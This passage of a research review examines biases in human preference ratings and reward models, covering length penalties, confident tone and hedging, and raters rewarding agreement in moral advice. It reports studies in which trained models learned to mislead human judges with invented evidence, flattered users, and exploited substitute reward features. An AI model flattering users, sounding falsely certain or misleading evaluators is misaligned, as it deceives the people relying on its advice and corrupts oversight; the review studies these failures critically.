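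Retraining is risky for moral advice. It would teach the reward model that advice to talk first is better than advice to report when both answers are equally long, although no rater had compared them at equal length. The new label comes from the reward model that the method is meant to correct. A classifier might also accept a shortened answer that had lost an important qualification. Asking people to compare the rewritten answers would avoid the first problem but require new ratings.

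### When a correction shifts the problem

A length correction can reduce length bias and still make a model worse. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases in which removing one unwanted feature from the reward leads training to exploit another. This can happen when such features tend to occur together and each helps the reward model predict quality. Hedging and length fit this description because hedges add words. Research reviewed by Lamparth's team also found that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. If the correction penalizes every word, then dropping a hedge both shortens the answer and makes it sound more confident.

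To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a recent reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

adjusted reward = reward-model score − λ × (tokens / 100)

They did four runs at each of three values of λ and then tested the resulting models.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
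| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average confidence stated in trivia answers | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Share of correct answers abandoned when the user objected | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the strongest penalty, the model's answers were shorter, but they were wrong more often on open-ended questions and expressed slightly more confidence. Without a penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the starting model's levels, so the penalty caused the change. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, so most of the new overconfidence came from the fall in accuracy. This makes the experiment better evidence that a length penalty can make a model worse in ways that are easy to miss than that training shifted from rewarding length to rewarding confidence. The researchers didn't check whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence in the new answers. They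 also used only one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Standard tests of reward models can miss such failures because they use a fixed set of answers that the trained model did not write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can reliably tell a successful correction from a substitution, the replacement of one unwanted feature with another. In their proof, they apply the same correction to one reward model and use it to train four different starting models. The test results are identical in all four cases, but after training some models are better and others worse, and some have shifted towards another unwanted feature. The remedy is to examine the trained model's own answers for changes in several features at once. None of the 30 published works on corrections that they surveyed reported enough to rule out a substitution.

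Testing a length correction on pooled answers to different prompts can mislead. On pooled answers, one re-examined correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The same-prompt result matters more because training and selection compare answers to the same prompt.

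The evidence that a length correction could increase sycophancy is indirect. In the experiment, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned under pressure did not change significantly. The evidence comes instead from 14,375 answers by eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Lamparth's team looked only at posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that an AI judge classified as endorsing the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and posts. When a separate question asked the models for only a verdict, their verdicts had no reliable association with the length of their full answers.

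A likely reason is that explaining to someone what they did wrong takes more words than reassuring them. A reward for length could then discourage flattery, and a penalty for length could encourage it. The training experiment did not test this for moral advice, because it measured sycophancy using questions with correct answers.

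## Do raters reward a confident tone?

Raters tend to mark down answers that express doubt, and they miss more mistakes in answers that sound sure. There is weaker evidence that they like emphatic certainty for its own sake, and on controversial topics they also mark down answers that assert a definite opinion. Unlike length, confidence can be a direct sign of whether an answer is true, provided the source is usually right when it sounds sure. Raters make a mistake when they trust the tone of a source that sounds equally sure when it is wrong.

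### Missed errors in assertive answers

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early experiment in which five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under different style instructions. One instruction told them to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", another told them to be cautious and uncertain, and two more varied how complex the language was. Raters saw the answers but not the instructions. One group scored the overall quality of 1,500 answers, a second marked errors in them, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. The instructions might also have changed how many mistakes the models really made, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

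| Instruction to the model | Answers in which raters marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, although the researchers found about twice as many. The raters had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but many apparently relied on how an answer sounded. Complex language had no clear effect on the number of factual errors they reported.

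The figures are rough. If the 300 checked examples were spread evenly over the five versions of the instructions, each version had about 60, so the 24.6% represents only about 15 answers. The researchers acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer factual claims, so they differed from the assertive ones in more than tone. The models are also old, and current ones make fewer mistakes. The remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot, which could make raters depend on tone more or less than they did.

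Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality, at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues leave open whether raters liked answers because they were assertive or found answers more assertive because they were good. Raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was. Since good answers are usually more persuasive, the correlation probably reflects content as well as tone.

### A penalty for doubt

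Later work suggests that raters dislike hedging more than they like expressions of certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted both kinds of phrase in four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and WebGPT. Hedges such as "perhaps" appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Phrases of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%, compared with 2.72%). In direct comparisons, plain statements did better than either. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that preference data reward confidence and penalise restraint. The phrase counts support the claim about restraint better than the claim about confidence. That support is modest, because the differences are small, one of the datasets is synthetic, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

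A reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger bias against hedging. Zhou's team gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a 99.7% chance that the plain one is preferred. The exact figure means little because openings without answers are an unusual input, but the model had clearly learned more than a slight bias.

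*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found the same leaning in five reward models, four of them recent. It compared answers that differed only in a hedge, such as "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Ideally, a reward model with knowledge of the subject would score correct answers above wrong ones, and a hedge would lower the score of a correct answer and raise that of a wrong one. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average.

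They reduced this bias without retraining by measuring the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for hedged and plain answers, then removing that component before the model computed a score. Afterwards, the reward models scored plain wording higher on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged wording higher on questions they had got wrong. The general penalty for hedging had masked a usable signal of when a hedge was appropriate.

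### Dogmatism and evasion

These tests used factual questions. Movva and colleagues used a method that finds which features of answers predict raters' choices. They found a more mixed pattern in datasets that include advice and matters of opinion.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Win-rate change |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
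| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Avoids moral and political judgments and controversial topics | +8 |

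The Reddit data differ from the rest because people wrote the answers and the preferred answer had at least twice as many upvotes as the other. Forum voters may reward a decisive voice more than paid raters do.

PRISM participants often discussed controversial subjects, so their ratings are the most relevant to moral questions. They marked down both definitive opinions and refusals to give an opinion. Movva's team takes this to mean that participants wanted the right amount of balance. That is plausible, but presenting both sides' arguments, measured as a separate feature, had no effect. The team's interpretation also doesn't clearly explain why avoiding moral judgments gained 8 points when declining to give an opinion lost 14. Participants may have accepted informative answers that didn't take sides, but disliked being told that the model had no opinions. Answers that didn't mention being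 an AI also gained 8 points, which is consistent with this.

In the case of the friend who pads expense claims, such raters might dislike both "You must report this today" and "This is a personal decision that I can't comment on". They might prefer advice to talk to the friend first, along with the reasons for it and what would change it. A model trained on their votes could learn to take a position without being dogmatic, which would be good.

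The largest penalties are for features that combine doubt with evasion. An answer can express doubt and still give advice, as in "I can't be sure from outside, but I would talk to your friend first", whereas "It's hard to say" on its own gives none. The HH-RLHF feature covers both kinds of answer, so its 14-point penalty doesn't show that raters dislike honest doubt. Movva and colleagues warn that a model could still learn from these votes to avoid expressing any uncertainty. The Community Alignment result is some evidence that raters tolerate conditional advice, though many of the questions there were practical ones about travel or hobbies.

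### Does preference-based training make models overconfident?

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but later training makes their calibration worse even when their accuracy improves. Later training also changes their tone. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3 and found that the base version and the one trained on example answers used more hedges than phrases of certainty, while the one trained on human preferences did the opposite.

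Raters' dislike of doubt is only one possible cause of models' overconfidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on identical data and finds that imitating correct answers kept a model well calibrated, while reinforcement learning and DPO did not. The rejected answers for DPO were random wrong labels or blanks, so they did not reflect any rater's taste for confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews another explanation, called preference collapse, in which optimisation concentrates probability on preferred answers and neglects alternatives that may also be correct. Strong optimisation can cause this by amplifying even a mild preference among raters.

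Tests with correct answers can also encourage overconfidence. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores higher on average, at 0.2. Training against a reward model doesn't always raise confidence, however. In the length experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, stated confidence stayed the same without a length penalty, although they started from a model its developer had already tuned to follow instructions.

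A more serious possibility is that training makes models more persuasive when they are wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. Thirty-five hired readers had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right. After the model was trained against a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, readers approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, though accuracy hardly changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In a programming task, the equivalent share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including economic statistics.

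Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious faults in the story experiment. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but training cut them off after 482. In an estimated 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could earn more reward by giving answers that sounded correct. When the researchers gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

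Chandna and colleagues' work shows that the original experiment is poor evidence about ordinary training, where a model usually has the information it needs. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human judgments, so their work doesn't show that the original readers were harder to fool than Wen and colleagues reported. They also accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead people.

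Moral advice resembles the faulty set-up in that a reward model scoring advice about the dishonest friend has no text in which to look up the right answer. The reward model is better placed than a judge who hasn't read the story, because it can assess the reasons an answer gives. But where it can't tell good reasons from plausible ones, training will reward plausible reasons whether or not they are good.

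### When is tone evidence on a moral question?

People can learn how to use a speaker's confidence if they find out when the speaker was right. Zhou's team tested this with a game in which an AI agent named the capitals of little-known countries and players decided whether to rely on each answer, with feedback after every round. When the agent sounded sure only of correct answers and hedged only wrong ones, players learned within about 20 rounds to rely on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. When the agent was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds, players chose correctly only 86% of the time in the remaining rounds, even though the agent's tone had become reliable. When it instead hedged five correct answers, they chose correctly 98% of the time.

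Developers can train a model's stated confidence with similar feedback. One common penalty is (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time does best by stating 0.7, which gives an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.30 if it always claims certainty. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training that rewarded justified confidence cut the rate of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence by more than a factor of ten. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a related method improved calibration on 16 benchmarks. Such training needs questions with known answers.

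Nobody can supply y, the correct answer, for whether to report a friend. Developers could use the majority view or an ethicist's verdict instead, but the model's confidence would then measure how likely those people are to agree with its advice, not how likely the advice is to be right. Some parts of the advice can be checked, such as whether the company's rules require staff to report false claims. A firm tone about those parts can be evidence that the model is right about them, if it has a good record on similar questions.

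Consistency is a partial test of whether a model's firmness is a reliable guide to the right answer. If the model firmly advises reporting the friend, then firmly advises against it when the user rewords the question, its firmness is not reliable. Giving the same advice both times proves less, since a model can be consistently wrong. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma as effectively random, supporting one side as often as the other. The advice still influenced people's judgments, whether or not it came with reasons.

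People's trust in moral advice from AI doesn't always change what they do. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni and Fernandes, 2024), people who didn't know who had written a set of moral evaluations rated GPT-4's higher than humans' on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI or human adviser. The AI stated its opinion more often, and participants found it more convincing and trustworthy, but the donations of those it advised did not differ from those of people who had a human adviser or none. Preference data record how people judge advice, so they can reward a convincing manner even when the advice has no effect on behavior.

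Uncertainty can also be the right response to a moral dilemma. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares how models and people choose between two patients who need a transplant, and finds that models express indecision much less often than people do. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) covers 220 contested questions, including moral dilemmas. All six models tested moved towards pressing their own view when asked for advice, though by very different amounts. Both papers study finished models, so they can't show how much of this decisiveness comes from raters.

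Firm wording can also be part of the moral content. "You must report this" is a claim about how strong the duty is, unlike "I'm certain", which describes the speaker's confidence. A rater who prefers "you must" to "you might consider" may do so because they believe the duty is strong. A better test of the effect of confidence alone would keep "you must report this" in both answers and add "I'm not sure, but I think" to one of them.

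## Do raters reward agreement with their own views?

Raters are somewhat more likely to choose the answer that agrees more with the user, and in one dataset this preference is especially strong when the user is wrong about a moral matter. It is harder to tell whether raters reward agreement with their own views, because most preference data record what the user wrote but not what the rater believed.

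Suppose the user who asks about the padded expense claims adds that reporting a friend would be a betrayal. One answer agrees and the other disagrees. A rater might pick the agreeing answer because they share the user's view, because they have no firm view but imagine being the user and welcome the support, or because the user is right and they recognise good advice. The vote is the same in all three cases, but only the third gives developers a good reason to make the model agree.

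### Where the claim comes from

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed evidence that human ratings encourage models to agree with users. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and how well an answer matched the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to predict the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. It stayed near the top when the researchers refitted the regression on different parts of the data or left out other features one at a time, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted choices better. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers. All else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen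 by at most about 6 points, from 50% to 56%. Together the features predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

However, the feature was broad. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so a meatless recipe for a vegetarian would count as a match. The feature also combined two labels, one for views the user stated and one for views they implied, which may have helped it rank so high. Truthfulness was a separate feature in the regression, so the result doesn't show whether agreement helped an answer more when the user was right or when the user was wrong.

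In another test, the team collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how probable Claude 2 rated each one. In every case a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers compared a sycophantic reply that argued persuasively that the user was right with a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", and with a full correction that explained the error.

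The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare denial 95% of the time. It usually scored a full correction above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. In 1,330 comparisons made without looking anything up, crowd workers also tended to prefer full corrections to sycophantic replies, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

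The 95% figure is partly due to comparing full-paragraph sycophantic replies with single-sentence corrections. The sycophantic replies also had an advantage over the full corrections, because a model instructed to deceive people wrote them and the researchers used a reward model to select the best of 4,096 attempts. More importantly, as Sharma and colleagues note, the crowd workers were not the users who held the misconceptions. Unless they shared the error, they had no view at stake. The experiment therefore measures how well raters detect a persuasive falsehood, which is close to the problem of confident wrong answers, and provides little evidence about whether people like being agreed with.

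### Agreement in personal advice

Moral advice seldom depends on a claim as easy to check as the colour of the sun. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) study what they call social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's desired self-image. A model can protect this image by validating the user's feelings, avoiding clear guidance, or accepting a doubtful description of the situation. It can also side with the user in a moral conflict, whichever side the user is on.

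To measure this last form, they used 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum, all by posters whom other users had judged not at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other party's perspective, and the models being tested gave a one-word verdict on each version. On average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. A consistent moral view of the conflict wouldn't normally produce this pattern, although some rewritten stories may have made the other party look better than the original did.

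The paper also reports that preference data reward social sycophancy. Across four datasets, its rate was higher in preferred answers than in rejected ones, though Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that the differences were small. An earlier version of the work, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), examined 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing or to suggest ways of coping instead of ways to change the situation. Raters therefore seem to have rewarded gentle wording more clearly than uncritical content.

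The preference for indirect language may be consistent with the evidence that raters mark down hedging, because indirect language here includes suggestions in place of commands. Someone with a difficult decision might prefer "you could talk to your friend first" to "talk to your friend first", and still dislike "it's hard to say".

People may judge advice differently when they are the ones receiving it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared how people responded to sycophantic and non-sycophantic models that advised them on personal conflicts. People who received sycophantic advice were less willing to repair the conflict, but they rated the answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. The sycophantic answers also mentioned the other person and that person's perspective less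 often, which may explain part of the effect, though that analysis was exploratory.

This is the most direct evidence that people reward agreement with their own side of a moral conflict, because the same people received the advice and judged it. It doesn't show how often this preference would determine which of two answers someone chooses. Seeing a critical answer next to a flattering one might remind them of the other person's side.

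### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

Agreement is sometimes warranted. If a user has been treated badly and says so, the right response is probably to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta therefore count agreement as sycophantic only when it is unwarranted. They use a language model as a grader, which first identifies the claims in a user's message and assigns each claim one of seven labels.

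| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Accurate and well supported | The Earth orbits the Sun |
| Partially valid | Contains some truth but omits something important | Cutting all carbohydrates is the healthiest diet |
| Invalid | Evidence refutes it | The Great Wall of China is visible from space |
| Unsupported | Could be tested, but lacks good evidence | Turmeric cures arthritis |
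| Contested | Evidence or reasonable opinion on both sides | Remote work is more productive |
| Religious or value-based | Rests on faith or values, so evidence can't settle it | Loyalty to a friend comes before loyalty to an employer |
| Unverifiable | Concerns the user's own experience or situation | My boss yelled at me today |

The loyalty example is not from the paper, but the others are. The grader then rates the answer's response to each claim from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Asking a clarifying question and leaving out a relevant concern fall in between. This agreeability score measures how far an answer leans towards the user, whether or not agreement is warranted. The grader also combines the validity label with the type of response into a separate yes-or-no flag for inappropriate agreement.

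One of the paper's examples shows why this is difficult in moral cases. A landlord ignored black mould for six months, and the tenant's daughter developed breathing problems. The tenant now plans to ruin the landlord's ratings by posting reviews from several accounts. The grievance is justified, but the plan is not. A good answer expresses sympathy, then explains the difference between an honest review and a set of fake ones. A sycophantic answer expresses sympathy for the plan as well. A rater might have chosen the sycophantic answer only because it expressed sympathy for the grievance.

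To check the grader, three of the researchers judged whether each of 299 answers contained inappropriate agreement, and discussed the cases where they differed. The grader matched the majority on 275 answers, or 92%. In all 24 mismatches it flagged agreement that the majority accepted, so it flags inappropriate agreement somewhat too often. On another 99 examples with labels that experts had agreed on, it was right 93% of the time.

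These figures apply to the yes-or-no flag, while the paper's main results use the agreeability score, which is less reliable for single pairs. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other AI models grade the same pairs, any two graders agreed on which answer was more validating, or that neither was, in only 54% to 61% of pairs. On average, though, all three graders found that raters leaned towards agreement in every dataset. Random grading errors would tend to hide a preference, so the true preference may be somewhat stronger than measured.

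### A weak preference for agreement

The paper's main measure is the agreeability margin:

margin = P(chosen answer is more validating) − P(chosen answer is less validating)

A margin of zero means that raters favour neither side. Bhattacharjee's team computed the margin for conversations in which the user made at least one claim.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more validating | Equal | Chosen answer less validating | Margin |
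|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, raters preferred the more validating answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. In the first two datasets, this preference for agreement is about as strong as the usual preference for longer answers.

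Unlike Sharma's regression, the margin does not control for other features of the answers. In Chatbot Arena the two answers usually come from different models, and a better model may also be warmer, so some of the margin could be a reward for quality.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken what they call the simple causal story, in which raters generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. The margins in favor of agreement were often largest where agreement was warranted, whereas a general preference would also favor agreement when users are wrong. For valid factual claims, the margins were +14.5 in HH-RLHF, +14.2 in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. Chosen answers were more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement, but only by 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 percentage points respectively.

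Those last figures are small partly because it was rare for only one answer in a pair to be flagged for inappropriate agreement. When this happened in HH-RLHF, the flagged answer won 58% of the time, almost the same rate as for validating answers in general. The figure was 55% in Chatbot Arena and about 50% in Community Alignment. So in HH-RLHF, at least, raters showed little sign of rewarding agreement less when it was unwarranted. This conclusion is uncertain because the grader tends to flag too much, so some of the flagged answers were probably fine.

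Raters also penalised answers that wrongly challenged the user. When only one answer in a Chatbot Arena pair did this, it lost 74% of the time, so voters disliked unjustified criticism more strongly than they liked unjustified agreement. In HH-RLHF, such an answer lost 59% of the time, so the two tendencies were about equally strong.

Raters do reward flattery in some kinds of conversation, and rewarding agreement can cause problems even when the agreement is warranted. If most users in a dataset are right, good answers will usually agree with them, and a reward model may learn to score agreement itself highly. It could then favor answers that agree with a user who is wrong. Bhattacharjee's team raises this possibility but didn't train a model on the ratings to test it. They recommend checking how often raters reward agreement with each kind of claim, and rebalancing the data before training.

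Sycophancy can also come from sources other than human votes. The same team chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small Llama model on the verdicts of an AI judge. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the judge's scoring instructions emphasised these values than when they emphasised the opposites. Across 14 finished models, placing a short profile of the user before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models were on average about as sycophantic before preference-based training as after it, even though the chosen answers in their preference data scored higher on an internal measure of sycophancy than the rejected ones.

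### Agreement on moral claims

The results for moral and interpersonal claims differ sharply between datasets.

| Moral or interpersonal claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |

On Chatbot Arena, the margin by which raters prefer the more validating answer is nearly three times as large for invalid moral claims as it is overall, and larger than for valid factual claims. This is what we would expect if raters simply reward agreement with their own views. The paper's conclusion that raters mostly reward agreement where it is appropriate therefore doesn't hold for moral conversations on that site. In Community Alignment, however, raters slightly preferred the answer that validated an invalid claim less.

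Most moral advice is closer to the contested claims, where HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena both show a substantial preference for validation. It is less clear whether this is a fault. If reasonable people disagree about whether to report a friend, supporting the user's choice may be sensible. But a model that learned to support whichever choice the user already favoured would give opposite advice to two users who disagreed about the same case, much like the models that absolved both parties to a conflict.

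The paper gives no confidence intervals for the margins in the table and reports only that each is based on more than 100 comparisons. A margin based on just 100 comparisons, half of them ties, would be uncertain by about 14 points in either direction. With that much uncertainty, the result for invalid claims on Chatbot Arena would still be clearly positive, but those for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment could easily be zero.

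The labels are also rough. Users made more than two claims per conversation on average, and each conversation took the label of its worst claim. A conversation could therefore count as both invalid and moral because the user made a false factual claim while discussing a moral problem. For example, the user with the dishonest friend might wrongly say that company rules allow employees to round up expenses, and add that friends should protect each other. An answer that accepted the false claim and one that endorsed the duty to protect friends would both count as validating, but the first would be a factual mistake and the second might not be a mistake at all.

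The grader is meant to put pure value judgments in a separate category, where the expected response is to engage respectfully without validating or challenging the user. Among American raters in Community Alignment, the margin for moral conversations in this category was −0.7, based on 138 pairs, which is no evidence of a preference either way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't extend to questions of advice, taste or values that have no reference answer. The strongest moral results therefore concern conversations that the grader classified as containing an identifiable error.

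### Does the way ratings are collected explain the differences?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the three datasets differ partly because their raters had different roles. A Chatbot Arena voter may choose whichever answer they personally like. A worker on HH-RLHF chose the more helpful answer while acting as the user. A Community Alignment rater took part in a project about diverse values and may have judged answers with those values in mind.

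Some other explanations for Community Alignment's lower margins don't fit the data well. The dataset contains more moral conversations than the other two, but its margins are also lower on contested moral claims alone. Language doesn't explain the gap either, because the overall margin among its English conversations was +0.7, even lower than in the full dataset. Its raters come from five countries, but this doesn't explain the gap on contested moral claims, where the margin among Americans was +5.0. That is still well below the margins in the other two datasets, although it is based on only 342 pairs.

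A more serious alternative is that the answers themselves explain the low margin. In Community Alignment, three of the four answers to each opening prompt had to represent diverse values, so two of them might recommend different priorities while being equally kind to the user. This would explain why 70% of pairs were tied on agreeability. Ties alone can't explain the low margin, since raters preferred the more validating answer in only 52% of the untied pairs. But the untied answers may have differed less in agreeability than those in the other datasets, or differed in other ways that mattered more to raters.

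In one part of HH-RLHF, workers picked the more harmful answer. Bhattacharjee's team describes only the helpfulness task, but if their sample included both parts, this could help explain why the margin for invalid moral claims was so much lower than for contested ones. It would also fit the fall in the HH-RLHF margin from 12.5 points when a wrong claim would do little harm to 2.9 when it could do serious harm. On Chatbot Arena, the same margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3.

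Among Community Alignment's American raters, the margin was +10.1 when users made invalid factual claims, about the same as HH-RLHF's overall margin, and −14.2 when users made contested claims about themselves. These figures come from 375 and 267 pairs, but each choice among four answers produced three pairs, so the figures are less certain than they would be if the pairs were independent. They still suggest that the same raters can reward agreement on one kind of claim and penalise it on another, which also counts against the idea that Community Alignment's procedure makes people resist flattery in general.

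Some evidence suggests that Chatbot Arena voters reward agreement when they want it. The grader also judged how open each user seemed to correction, which is a clue to the voter's attitude because voters normally write their own prompts. When users made invalid claims but seemed open to correction, the site's margin was −3.5, a slight lean towards the more challenging answer. When users made valid claims but seemed closed to correction, the margin was +21.8, towards the less challenging answer. The two groups probably asked about different things, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of attitude.

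The rater's role is therefore a plausible explanation, but these data can't confirm it. Researchers could test it directly by showing the same pairs of answers to the person who wrote the prompt, to someone asked to imagine being that person, and to an outside judge with written standards. If the preference for validating invalid moral claims disappeared among the outside judges, the collection procedure would be the likely cause. If it remained, the answers themselves would be a more likely cause. The people in each role would need to be similar, since raters may also come from different groups.

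### Whose view does the answer agree with?

Of the three large datasets, Chatbot Arena comes closest to showing whether a response agrees with the rater's own view, because voters write their own prompts. But a prompt may be a test, a joke or a piece of fiction, and the site doesn't ask voters what they believe. For example, a voter who writes that a friend's fraud is harmless may only want to see which model objects.

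The workers who rated responses in HH-RLHF also wrote the user messages, but they were paid to do so and might have invented a quarrel just to have something to ask about. An agreeing answer might then match the invented user's view, the worker's own view, or both. The dataset can show that workers rewarded agreement with the user, but not whether they shared the user's view.

Community Alignment records more about its raters, including their politics and, for many comparisons, their written reasons for choosing an answer. Researchers could use these to test whether people favour answers that fit their own outlook even when the prompt gives no hint of it. The penalty for answers about sustainability, which varied with raters' politics, suggests that some do. The agreeability margin can't detect such a preference, because it compares the answer only with what the user wrote.

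None of these datasets records which views are correct. Bhattacharjee's validity labels partly make up for this, and they work best for claims that someone could check. The misconceptions in Sharma's study mostly have clear answers, but the study leaves out the rater's own views. The experiments on personal conflicts involve the participants' own side, but a preference for supportive advice isn't evidence of which side was right.

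One could adapt the test with two versions of a conflict to study raters. In the expenses case, raters would read the story as told by the user, who feels obliged to report the friend, and as told by the friend, who feels betrayed. Each time, they would choose between an answer that supports the writer and one that supports the other person. Raters who supported the writer both times would be rewarding agreement with the user, while those who supported the same person both times would be applying their own moral view. Showing whether that view was right would take a moral argument rather than more votes.

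## Do ratings depend on who the raters are and how they work?

Ratings vary somewhat with a rater's sex, politics, ethnicity and age, but people in the same group differ from one another much more than the groups differ on average. Reporting on data work describes low pay, heavy workloads and disturbing material, but it is still unclear whether these conditions affect ratings. There is better evidence that the same person often gives very different scores to nearly identical material.

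### Who rates the answers

Early preference data came from small groups of people. Zhang and colleagues count only 115 workers behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, who averaged more than 1,400 comparisons each, so one busy worker's habits could noticeably affect the data. According to research that Lodoen and Orchard summarise, Anthropic's workers were mostly white, while about half of OpenAI's were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. OpenAI chose workers partly because they often agreed with one another (76% of the time), and Anthropic chose them partly because they wrote well. Selecting for agreement removes careless workers, but it can also remove careful ones who see a question differently.

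Later datasets have broader pools of raters, but the pools still have gaps. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's 1,500 participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer dataset on values, counts nine PRISM participants from India, nine from Japan, and one each from Brazil and Malaysia. These are too few to show how people in those countries rate answers. Community Alignment is stronger here, since 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English, and 2,215 of its 3,603 raters belong to samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in five countries.

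The public HH-RLHF data don't show which rater made which choice, so nobody can use them to compare groups of raters. PRISM and Community Alignment link choices to individual raters.

### Measured differences between groups

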